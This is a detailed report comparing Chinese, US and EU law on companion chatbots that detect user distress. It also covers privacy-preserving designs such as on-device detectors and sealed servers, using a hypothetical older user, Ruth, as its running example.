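The ban on imitating older users' relatives might have covered a product like Hyodol's grandchild doll, or only copies of a user's actual family. Article 23 of the draft also changed, though this was less noticed. It had required providers that discovered major security risks involving users to restrict or suspend service to those users, keep records and report to the authorities. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, took this to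 refer to users who themselves pose a significant risk. The equivalent article in the final version concerns risks in the service and requires providers to keep records but not to report. This removed one express way for information from private conversations to reach the state, although providers must still cooperate with inspections.

Technical standards may settle how much emotional inference the rules demand in practice. When Singer and Sheehan wrote in February, the standards committee TC260 had asked for submissions, and one of its members, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, had proposed a test for "emotional interaction". A dialogue would count if it met two of three criteria:

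- the system's emotion recognition is switched on;
- the results of that recognition affect its replies;
- it has a "structured empathetic style".

A companion without emotion recognition could meet only the last of these, so the rules would not apply to it. A provider that kept a promise not to infer emotion could therefore also avoid the duty to help users in distress. Hong was writing about the draft, and the final definition contains no such test.

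### Companion chatbot laws in the United States

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) surveys the state laws as they stood on 1 September. Laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington had passed laws that take effect in 2027. All twelve require a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring them to help. Several also cover other risks, such as severe emotional crises, violence towards others or eating disorders.

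New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. Its central section, New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), prohibits providing an AI companion without a protocol for taking "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm" by a user. If the companion detects such an expression, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 line. The section does not require the provider to keep a record, report to the state or contact anybody else.

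The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) includes "emotional recognition algorithms", a term that covers software that analyzes sentiment in text or interprets voices, faces or gait. The law lists these algorithms as one technology that a companion may contain, but does not require providers to use them. To count as an AI companion, a system must remember earlier sessions or preferences, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The law does not require providers to store conversations, but a companion that erased everything about its user each night would probably fall outside the law, leaving that user without its protection.

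New York also requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires it at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Because the notice follows a fixed schedule, nobody has to judge whether the user is dependent, as they do for China's reminder about overdependence. Under New York State Senate's *Enforcement*, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so two days at the maximum rate would roughly match the highest fine in the Chinese Measures.

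California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), applies from 2026 and mainly regulates what the chatbot tells the user. An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service if the user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", and the operator must publish details of the protocol online.

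From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols. The reports must not include personal information about users. The office will publish data from the reports. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

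An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report publicly how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself brought the subject up, with independent auditors checking their compliance, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. According to a later analysis for the Legislature, amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games, and the bill lost some support as a result. The speaker exemption doesn't cover devices that sustain a relationship across conversations or are likely to elicit an emotional response, so a robot like ElliQ would probably not qualify.

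### Telling someone else about an adult

Neither California nor New York requires a provider to tell a third party that an adult is in danger, and Tobey and colleagues describe no such duty in the other ten states. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon come closest, requiring protocols to include escalation when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, the AI itself provides "additional intervention" if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, and the provider must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how. In Colorado and Georgia, escalation could in principle mean involving another person.

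The survey is good evidence but not conclusive. Tobey and colleagues name Hawaii's law as the only one besides Oregon's that refers even indirectly to clinical practice, because it requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. California's law has the same requirement, so they may have missed other details too. Colorado's attorney general proposed rules in August that may affect how the state enforces its law.

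The California and New York statutes neither require nor forbid alerts to people outside the conversation. Companies in those states can choose whether to offer a feature like ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, whereas Chinese providers must offer something similar and can't make it opt-in.

### Emotion, storage, age and errors

| Law | Must the provider read emotion? | Must it store anything? | Rules on older people | Rules on error rates |
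|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, draft | Yes, including dependence | Contacts for minors and older users, network logs, records of major risks | Emergency contacts, alerts, no imitated relatives | None |
| China, final | Partly, to notice extreme emotions and overdependence | Contacts, network logs, records of major risks | Guidance, warnings and help with using the service | None |
| New York | No, it reacts to what users express | No | None | None |
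| California | No, it reacts to what users express | A yearly count of referrals | None | None, but "evidence-based methods" |

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a Chinese comparison of the draft with the New York and California laws, suggests a reason for the difference in the emotion column. It argues that American law leaves the relationship with a companion to the user's choice and intervenes only in extremes such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and regulates the relationship itself. That fits most of the texts, although a state that requires a response to any "severe emotional crisis" has moved some way towards assessing how users feel.

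Even a duty to respond to what users say requires interpretation. Neither California nor New York defines suicidal ideation, so the provider has to decide whether Ruth's "ready to go" counts. Because it could face a lawsuit or a daily penalty, it has an incentive to refer her just in case. That caution is tolerable when the response is only a helpline number, though Ruth may tire of hearing it every night. In China, the same caution could lead to repeated calls to her daughter.

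New York's law depends on what users say, so a companion could comply fully and never respond to an older user who wants to die but talks only about aches. China's requirement that companions notice extreme emotion might reach a few more such people, but not those who stay calm.

California's phrase "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" could also be read as calling for assessment, since measuring how suicidal someone is goes further than recognising that she has mentioned suicide. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators may have to monitor and analyse conversations to identify the risk, and may end up keeping sensitive mental health information, in tension with their privacy obligations. The annual report requires only a count of referrals, but an operator that expects to be sued may want proof that it showed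 a particular user the helpline number on a particular night. Escalation for repeated signs of crisis also requires the system to keep a record of earlier signs, at least for the length of a conversation and perhaps for weeks.

None of the four texts in the table sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity, or requires a provider to publish either. Article 10 of the Chinese Measures comes closest, since it requires providers to find and correct what Geopolitechs translates as "system bias" and City-Yuwa as systematic error. A regulator could use that to ask whether a detector misreads older people, but the article does not mention detectors. If each flag in the earlier illustration of a million users led to a referral, California's referral count would give the state the total but not show that most of the flags were false. An operator could report more referrals because its users were in greater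 distress, because its detector had improved, or because it had started flagging more users who were not in distress.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, but the most recent laws in California and New York are about children. California's governor signed a set of bills in September that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 bans unsafe chatbot features for minors (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Providers will have to check users' ages by several methods and then delete the age data. Ruth may have to prove that she is not a child before she can talk to her companion, and the provider will not be allowed to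 keep the data that might show she is 81.

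## Laws that limit emotional inference

Even when one law requires a provider to score Ruth's remarks, other laws limit what it may infer, how long it may keep the result and who may see it. In the European Union, the main such law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also binds foreign companies that offer services to people there. The EU's AI Act adds rules on emotion recognition. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a provider there faces state laws and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive consumers.

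### Is a deleted score still profiling?

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone. This is much wider than the ordinary sense of building up a file on a person. The full definition, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, includes analysing or predicting a person's health, interests or behaviour as examples.

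Suppose Ruth writes "ready to go" to a companion, which gives the message a suicide-risk score of 0.62, shows her a helpline number and deletes the score a second later. Her message is personal data because it is linked to her account, and software processes it to estimate her mental health or likely behavior. The definition of profiling does not require the company to keep the score, combine it with anything else or act on it. Deleting the score doesn't avoid the definition, because "processing", as reproduced in *Article 4 definitions*, includes both "use" and "erasure or destruction". If the company tells Ruth "we do not profile you", that may therefore be true in the sense she understands but wrong in law.

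The company could reply that its software evaluated a sentence, not a person. A filter that looks for "kill myself" and displays a helpline number sorts text, much as a spam filter does, without estimating anything about the writer. This reply has some support from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which examined Samaritans Radar. In *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?*, the ICO describes profiling as analysing someone's "personality, behaviour, interests and habits", which fits a pattern better than a single remark. According to Pinsent Masons, the ICO has also pointed to an anomaly between the GDPR's definition of profiling and the way other parts of the GDPR describe it.

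The reply may work for the simplest filters, but it fails once the software produces a risk score for a user. Thomas Helbing's *Profiling (Article 4(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, notes that the definition of profiling covers predictions of future states as well as existing characteristics. The reply also weakens as detectors improve, because a system that uses Ruth's habits to interpret her sentence is plainly evaluating Ruth.

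Luka, the company behind Replika, wrote in a letter to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it did no profiling. The same letter described filters that recognise "keywords, phrases and patterns associated with harmful behaviour", including self-harm, and prompt the chatbot to change the subject or offer self-help resources. *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Garante's decision against the company, records both statements but does not rule on whether the filters amounted to profiling.

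Profiling is not illegal in itself, but users have rights over it, and falsely denying that it happens could breach the GDPR's transparency requirement. A provider would do better to tell users that its software checks each message for signs that they may harm themselves and deletes the result straight away.

### What a detector may use and keep

The GDPR principles most relevant to a distress detector are in Article 5. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation limits the company to data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for those purposes. Storage limitation allows it to keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purposes require.

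If a provider scores Ruth's messages to check whether she is in danger tonight, it can't use the scores to choose her advertisements. It would also be hard for a council to use them to decide how many hours of care she gets, as English councils did with data from home sensors. Training a model is a separate purpose too. Luka told the Garante that it distinguished between running the chatbot and developing its language model, but the regulator faulted its privacy policy for not explaining this to users.

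Minimisation is harder to apply because it depends on which methods work. If asking "Ready to go where?" is enough, the provider will struggle to show that it needs a score. But the data must also be adequate, so a provider could argue for a personal baseline. It would need evidence that the baseline improves accuracy. The two-week trial of the companion PAIR does not provide that evidence, because PAIR's errors did not reliably fall as its memory filled.

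The GDPR sets no fixed storage period. A flag may be useful until a reviewer has checked it, or for a few days in case Ruth repeats the remark. There seems to be little reason to keep it for years, yet Intuition Robotics keeps personal information for at least six years after a user leaves. Luka told the Garante that it kept data for as long as it considered "reasonably necessary" for a safe and enjoyable experience. The regulator found that Luka's policy stated neither a storage period nor the criteria for setting one.

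Article 5 also requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. If Ruth explains that she was going to bed, the provider should remove the entry suggesting that she was suicidal. The entry would mislead whoever reads it next, even if it accurately records that the software produced a score of 0.62. Ruth also has a right to a copy of her data, including any scores the software gave her.

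### When a feeling becomes health data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of data, including health data, unless an exception applies. Health data means information about someone's physical or mental health that reveals something about their health status. A score for depression or suicide risk fits that definition, but a label such as "sad this evening" may not, because sadness is not an illness.

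The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories of personal data broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published declarations of private interests online, including the names of spouses and partners. A reader can usually infer someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The court held that data from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact receives the same protection as data that reveals it directly.

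Two later judgments strengthened this reading. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company meant to obtain it. In a 2024 case about a pharmacy that sold through Amazon (C-21/23), it treated customers' orders for medicines as health data even though the customers might have been buying for someone else. A false alarm about Ruth's state of mind is therefore likely to be as legally sensitive as a correct one.

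Taken to its limit, this reasoning would make almost anything health data, including a box of tissues or a conversation at three in the morning. None of these cases concerned a mood inferred by software, so the boundary is uncertain. A single label of "sad" is probably ordinary personal data, but a month of such labels in order could reveal depression. A companion for older people will hold health data anyway, because its users talk about their medication and their hip problems.

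Even if emotional data fell outside the special categories, a provider would still have to comply with the rest of the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a 2022 case about Budapest Bank, which used AI to analyse the voices of customers and employees. Hungary's regulator treated the results as ordinary personal data, but still found several breaches of the GDPR and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions.

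### Which legal grounds could serve

A company needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR for everything it does with personal data. To process health data, it also needs an exception under Article 9. Luka relied on its contract with users as the legal basis for running the chatbot. A contract can justify processing an ordinary conversation, but it is not one of the exceptions for health data.

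Explicit consent is the most suitable legal ground for a companion that scores distress, and it must be specific, informed and freely given. Luka argued that people who share sensitive details spontaneously have given explicit consent. This argument is weak, though the Garante's final decision did not rule on it. When Ruth tells a companion that she misses her husband, she agrees to be heard and perhaps answered, but she has not agreed to let software estimate her risk of suicide. Consent also becomes less dependable if she loses the capacity to give it.

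The exception for "vital interests" covers matters of life and death, but for health data it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. It would apply if Ruth were unconscious after a fall, but not if she is talking, clear-headed and has refused alerts. Some people in a suicidal crisis may be incapable of consenting, but a company with only a transcript would have difficulty judging that. Even where the exception justifies a call for help, it hardly justifies the months of scoring that came before.

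A legal obligation can also be a basis under Article 6, but only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so China's Interim Measures and New York's companion law don't count. Article 9 has no general exception for legal obligations. A member state would need to pass a law that serves a "substantial public interest" and contains safeguards. The UK, whose data protection law derives from the GDPR, has a similar law. Its Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to process health data without consent to protect an at-risk adult from harm, for example where asking for consent would undermine the protection.

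In a country without such a law, a provider could be in difficulty if Ruth has refused all alerts and then describes a plan to kill herself. The provider would have a good ethical case for contacting someone who can reach her in time, but the legal basis for doing so is uncertain. A regulator might well decline to punish a call that saved a life, but it would have less reason to be lenient if the provider had sent many similar alerts about people who were not in danger.

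### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A question in the chat has no such effect, but a police visit does, and a message that leads Ruth's daughter to look for a care home might.

A provider can automate such a decision if the user explicitly consents and can obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If the decision relies on health data, the only alternative to explicit consent is a law that serves a substantial public interest.

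Human review takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the reviewer actually makes the decision. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), a 2023 case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders drew strongly on it. A distress score that reviewers almost always follow could be treated the same way. To avoid this, a provider has to show reviewers enough of the conversation to form their own view. This makes alerts fairer, but it breaks any promise that staff won't read users' conversations.

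### Facebook's suicide-prevention scanning

In November 2017, years before companion chatbots became common, Facebook announced that software would look for signs of suicidal thoughts in posts and live videos across most of the world, but not in the EU. The software passed worrying posts to reviewers, who could show the user sources of help or contact the emergency services. Users could not opt out.

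In 2020 the company introduced part of the system in Europe for Facebook and Instagram. The software could find posts about suicide and self-harm and make them less visible or sometimes remove them. But it did not refer them to reviewers who could arrange help, although getting users help was the best reason for scanning their posts. The company cited privacy rules and continuing discussions with the Irish regulator.

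No court decided that the GDPR required this arrangement, and a company with cautious lawyers may give up more than it has to. Still, the episode shows the risk of removing human involvement to protect privacy. Deleting a post could protect other people who might have seen it, but the person who wrote it still needs help.

### The AI Act covers voices and faces, but not text

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data produced by technical processing of their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This definition covers a companion that judges a user's mood from their face or tone of voice, but not software that analyses only their words. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists inference from written text among the European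 Commission's examples of what falls outside the Act's ban.

The way Ruth types may count as biometric data under the EU AI Act, even though the content of her messages does not. According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the Commission's guidelines treat inferring emotions from keystrokes as biometric. A companion that turns speech into text and analyses only the transcript, as PAIR did, probably falls outside the Act's rules on emotion recognition, but the GDPR still applies to the transcript.

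The Act's preamble bases its caution on scientific doubts, including limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These correspond closely to three of the four conditions that Barrett and her colleagues set for inferring emotion from a face. But inferring emotion from text also produces errors. When language models labelled the emotions in social media posts, their labels often differed from the writers' own. The distinction between biometric data and text therefore does not separate unreliable methods from reliable ones.

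The definition includes intentions, so it would cover software that infers from Ruth's voice that she means to kill herself. It excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness. Depression is less clear because, as the Future of Privacy Forum observes, the rules do not distinguish mood from emotion. The maker of a voice test for depression could argue that the test detects a medical condition, not a feeling.

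#### Workplaces and schools

Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover Ruth's conversations at home. But the guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly, as any physical or virtual space where people work, so her sitting room becomes one when a care worker visits. If the companion also scored the care worker's irritation, its operator could break the ban. The guidelines discuss a similar problem in shops that monitor customers, and call for safeguards to ensure that "no employees are being tracked".

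The EU AI Act bans the use of AI to infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, this exception does not cover general wellbeing checks, such as detecting stress or burnout, and therapeutic uses need a certified medical device. A care home that wants to monitor its residents' voices therefore has to exclude its staff's voices from the analysis.

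#### High-risk systems and the duty to give notice

The EU AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk where it does not ban it. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, as White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists emotion recognition among the systems with the new date.

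The duties on providers of high-risk systems could help older users more than the laws that require companions to detect distress. Providers will have to train these systems on data sufficiently representative of the people they will be used on, and state each system's accuracy in its instructions. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups. These rules would make it difficult to sell a voice detector trained on 30-year-olds for use with 80-year-olds.

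The Act lets some systems out of the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, but never if they profile people, as the GDPR defines profiling. Scoring Ruth's voice may therefore keep a provider's product in that category, even if the provider deletes the score at once.

The AI Omnibus did not postpone the main transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. A company that operates an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it. A companion must also make clear that it is an AI, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that this duty was not postponed. If a companion infers mood from text alone, the duty to tell users about it comes from the GDPR instead. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but according to White & Case they were still under negotiation when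 the AI Omnibus took effect.

### The Replika fine

Italy's case against Replika is the best-known privacy action against a companion app. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing risks to children and vulnerable people, and the company blocked the app there. In June the regulator suspended the order on conditions that included age checks and a better privacy policy. It reached its final decision in April 2025 and announced a €5 million fine the following month.

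The decision judged Replika as it was on 2 February 2023, and found three main failures:

- Luka had not identified a legal basis for each thing it did with users' data, including developing its language model.
- Its privacy policy was available only in English, gave no storage periods and could mislead users about transfers of their data to the United States.
- It had no way of checking users' ages, although it said that the service was for adults. The system asked only for a name, email address and gender, and did not block users who said they were under 18.

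The Garante treated the third failure as a breach of data minimisation, because a service meant for adults had no need for children's data. But protecting children's data can itself require monitoring users. The regulator wanted Luka to analyse users' language for signs that they were children, and in 2025 it criticised the company because its system reacted only when users explicitly said they were under 18.

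The Garante penalised Luka partly for failing to identify its legal bases for processing data. It left the validity of the bases Luka later named to a separate investigation. In *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, Mills (2026) describes the fine too broadly, as partly a penalty for processing emotional data without a sufficient legal basis. The Garante did not decide whether a companion may infer distress, or whether doing so produces health data, so the case is not a precedent on emotional inference, though it is a strong warning about vague privacy policies.

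The privacy policy also mistakenly described a right concerning automated decisions, which suggested that Replika made such decisions about its users. Luka denied this, and the regulator accepted the denial as further evidence that the policy was misleading. A company can thus break the transparency rules by overstating its monitoring as well as by hiding it.

Luka has appealed, and the Garante's notices describe the case as pending. A separate ruling about OpenAI could affect it. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI without considering whether the company had broken the GDPR. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which Ireland's regulator recognised as its European base before the Garante reached its decision. From then on, only the Irish regulator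 could lead the case.

Luka told the Garante that it had a base too, in the Netherlands. But it gave no company name or registered office, and the regulator found no evidence that the base existed. Unless Luka can prove that it does, it cannot rely on OpenAI's argument.

### The United States: sensitive data and broken promises

HIPAA covers health plans, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them. It usually doesn't cover a companion that Ruth buys for herself, though many Americans assume it protects whatever they say about their health. *Deploying AI Companions in Elder Care*, a guide from the law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson, warns that this can change depending on how the companion is used. If a nurse copies a companion's summary into a patient's notes, a record of casual chat can become protected health information.

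Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, was written to fill this gap. It protects information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future physical or mental health, and expressly includes health information inferred from other data, including by machine learning. If a provider concludes from Ruth's late nights and short answers that she is depressed, that conclusion is protected, even though the hours and word counts might not be. A company may collect such data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the consumer has requested. It may share the data only with separate consent, or as far as necessary to provide what the consumer requested.

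Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025 and applies to data processing from April 2026 onward, is stricter about consent. Even with a person's agreement, a company may collect or use sensitive data, including data it uses to identify someone's mental health, only if this is "strictly necessary" for a specific product or service the person has requested. A depression score might be necessary if Ruth asked for a companion that checks on her, but not if she asked only for company in the evenings and ticked a box agreeing to be scored. The rule encourages providers to offer monitoring as a separate service, which users can refuse without losing the companion. The act also allows companies to take immediate steps to protect someone's life or physical safety.

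State law can also explain some odd wording in privacy policies. California lets consumers limit how companies use their sensitive data, but exempts data that a company does not process to infer characteristics about them. OpenAI says it does not process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you." This wording closely follows the exemption, so OpenAI is probably explaining to users in some states why a particular right does not apply.

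#### What the FTC does about broken promises

The FTC can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. In 2023 it acted against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had promised to keep clients' health information private. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp had passed clients' email addresses and information from their questionnaires to Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. It also objected to a seal on the website that implied compliance with HIPAA. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising.

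The FTC can also require a company to delete models it built with the data. Everalbum, a photo storage app, told users it would delete their photographs if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept the photographs. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete them and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' images. A companion provider that trained a distress detector on conversations it had promised to erase could have to delete the detector too.

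In the United States, the FTC judges a statement such as "we do not profile you" by what a reasonable consumer would take it to mean, so a score that is discarded within a second might not make it deceptive. In the EU, the same statement may be false under a legal definition that few users have read. A promise that nobody will hear about a conversation is riskier if the product can alert a relative. When a company aims its claims at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand them. Hinshaw & Culbertson warn that incomplete disclosures can look deceptive when a device is presented as a "friend" or "care partner", especially to people with cognitive impairment.

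According to Mills, three organisations filed a complaint with the FTC in January 2025 accusing Luka of deceptive marketing. A complaint is a request for action, not a finding of wrongdoing. The FTC has limited staff, and it has less basis for a deception case against companies that make no clear promises. A provider could respond by promising less, which would inform users better without giving them more protection.

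### Ruth in Dublin and in Seattle

Suppose Ruth bought her companion herself, can make her own decisions, and has been told in plain words how it works. The table compares what the provider could lawfully do with her data in Ireland, under EU law, and in Washington State.

| Use of Ruth's data | Dublin | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Score her words for suicide risk | With explicit consent | With consent, or if necessary for a safety check she requested |
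| Score her tone of voice | With explicit consent and notice of emotion recognition; high-risk duties from December 2027 | As for her words |
| Keep a flag for a week | If her consent covers it and the provider can show why it needs a week | If the week fits the purpose she agreed to |
| Tell her daughter that she seems low | With explicit consent to that alert | With separate consent, or if necessary for an alert service she requested |
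| Tell her daughter about a plan for tonight, after Ruth has refused alerts | If Ruth is incapable of consenting, or a suitable national law allows it | Uncertain, because the state's health data act has no express exception for saving a life |

The provider can easily justify keeping a flag for a week if it uses that time to see whether Ruth repeats a worrying remark, or to let her challenge an alert, but less easily if it simply deletes all its files every Sunday. If Ruth explains on Tuesday that she meant bed, the provider should delete the flag that day. She can ask for its deletion in both places.

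The message to Ruth's daughter should contain less than the flag. "Your mother may need a call tonight" could be enough, whereas a transcript would also reveal what Ruth thinks of her son-in-law. Under EU law, this limit follows from data minimisation. In Washington, it depends more on what Ruth agreed to share, so the consent form should show her a sample message.

Once Washington's companion chatbot law takes effect in 2027, a provider there could argue that some scoring is a necessary part of any companion service, whether or not the user asked for it. That argument is reasonable for a check that leads to a helpline number, but it does not extend to telling Ruth's daughter, which the law does not require.

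The emergency in the last row is easier to handle if the provider asks about it in advance. When Ruth sets up the companion, the provider could ask whether she would accept an alert if she ever described a plan to end her life that night, even if she wanted no other alerts. If she agrees, the provider has consent for that case in both cities. If she says no, the provider knows that she has considered the question, and it will have to decide whether to act without her permission.

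## Designs that detect distress and keep less data

Consent forms and laws restrict what a provider may do with Ruth's conversations. Engineers can also restrict what the provider is technically able to do with them by changing where the distress detector runs and what data the system keeps afterwards. The table compares five designs.

| Design | What enters | What software computes | What remains | Who can see it |
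|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score and delete | The current conversation | A risk score | Nothing from the detector | The provider's staff, if it lets them look in time |
| On-device detector | The current conversation | A risk score | Nothing, or a log on the device | Anyone who can unlock the device |
| Sealed server | Encrypted messages | A risk score, inside protected hardware | The type and severity of any alert | The provider sees the alert but not the messages |
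| User-held record | Talking time or saved chats | Change from the user's normal pattern | A record that only the user's key opens | The user, and anyone who has the key |
| Aggregate analysis | Many users' conversations | Patterns across groups | Group summaries | Staff, researchers and sometimes the public |

### Scoring one conversation

The simplest design uses only the current conversation. Software scores the user's messages for signs of distress, and if the score is high enough, the companion asks a follow-up question. For example, it might respond to "I'm ready to go" with "Ready to go where?" The server deletes the score when the conversation ends. This protects the user's privacy very little if the provider keeps the transcript, because anyone who has it can run the detector again.

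*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes a less intrusive detector that checks only the AI's replies. It might catch a companion that answered "ready to go" with a cheerful goodbye, and the provider could then correct the companion. But it would not show whether Ruth was in danger, and the paper warns against using the detector's results to judge particular users or conversations.

A single conversation may be enough to reveal that someone plans to die tonight, but some risks only become visible over several conversations. Suppose Ruth says on Monday that she can't face another winter, and on Thursday asks whether taking too many of her heart tablets is dangerous. A detector with no record of Monday's conversation would probably treat her question as ordinary caution, since a careful patient might ask the same thing.

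OpenAI's partial remedy is the "safety summary", a short factual note about earlier signs of danger. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a specially trained model writes these notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious concern. The company keeps them for a limited but unspecified time. In its tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. OpenAI gave no starting figure, so that could mean a rise from 20% to about 28%, or from 70% to about 97%.

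The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of them probably contained mistakes. A wrong note about Ruth's bedtime phrase could affect how ChatGPT treats her until the note expires. A provider that uses such notes also can't promise that it stores no inferences.

### Running the detector on Ruth's device

If the companion and the detector both run on Ruth's tablet, her words don't have to reach the company. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) consider AI features less concerning when the device does all the computing.

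Distress detectors are already small enough to run on a phone. *Menta* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-billion-parameter model to detect stress, depression and suicide risk. The model ran in real time on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, using about 3 GB of memory. It was more accurate on stress and depression than models more than three times its size, though the abstract doesn't claim this for suicide risk. The researchers trained it on social media posts, which may not resemble an old woman's conversation at bedtime. Their workflow also includes saving a log, so a local detector may still keep data.

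*Beyond Scale* (2025) found small models comparable to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, at understanding text about mental health. But one of its tests of suicide risk covered 100 people, 75 of whom were at risk. A program that flagged everyone would have been right 75% of the time, so the test is weak evidence of how the models would perform in ordinary use, where few people are at risk.

A local detector adds little privacy if the companion's replies come from a server, because the provider receives Ruth's words anyway. It also makes errors harder to find. If the tablet alerts Ruth's daughter directly, no reviewer can stop a false alert, and the company may never learn of it.

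### Sealed servers

A large companion model has to run on a server. With fully homomorphic encryption, the server could in principle process Ruth's messages without decrypting them. This protects messages as well as ordinary end-to-end encryption does, but according to *AI Assistants*, from the newsletter nyudetail, it is far too slow for today's AI models.

The practical alternative is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, such a system must prevent data from being copied off the machine, run exactly the software the user expects, and let the user's device obtain mathematical proof of this, called attestation.

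*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that sealing reduced the throughput of Nvidia's H100 chips by only 4% to 8%. But *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that shortcuts to improve performance can cause catastrophic security failures.

WhatsApp uses sealed servers for AI features such as message summaries. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security firm's review of the system before launch found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the server loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint of its software. A malicious employee could have used those settings to load code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. In another, an attacker who broke in once could have saved the server's proof of identity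 and reused it on a fake server indefinitely.

WhatsApp's owner, Meta, fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly before launch, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits concludes that sealed servers can protect privacy if developers get hundreds of details right. Ruth can't check those details herself, so how much she can trust the promise depends on the people who audit them.

Sealed hardware also doesn't limit what the software infers. A program running inside it could score Ruth's mood every minute, send her daughter a weekly report, and still have a valid attestation.

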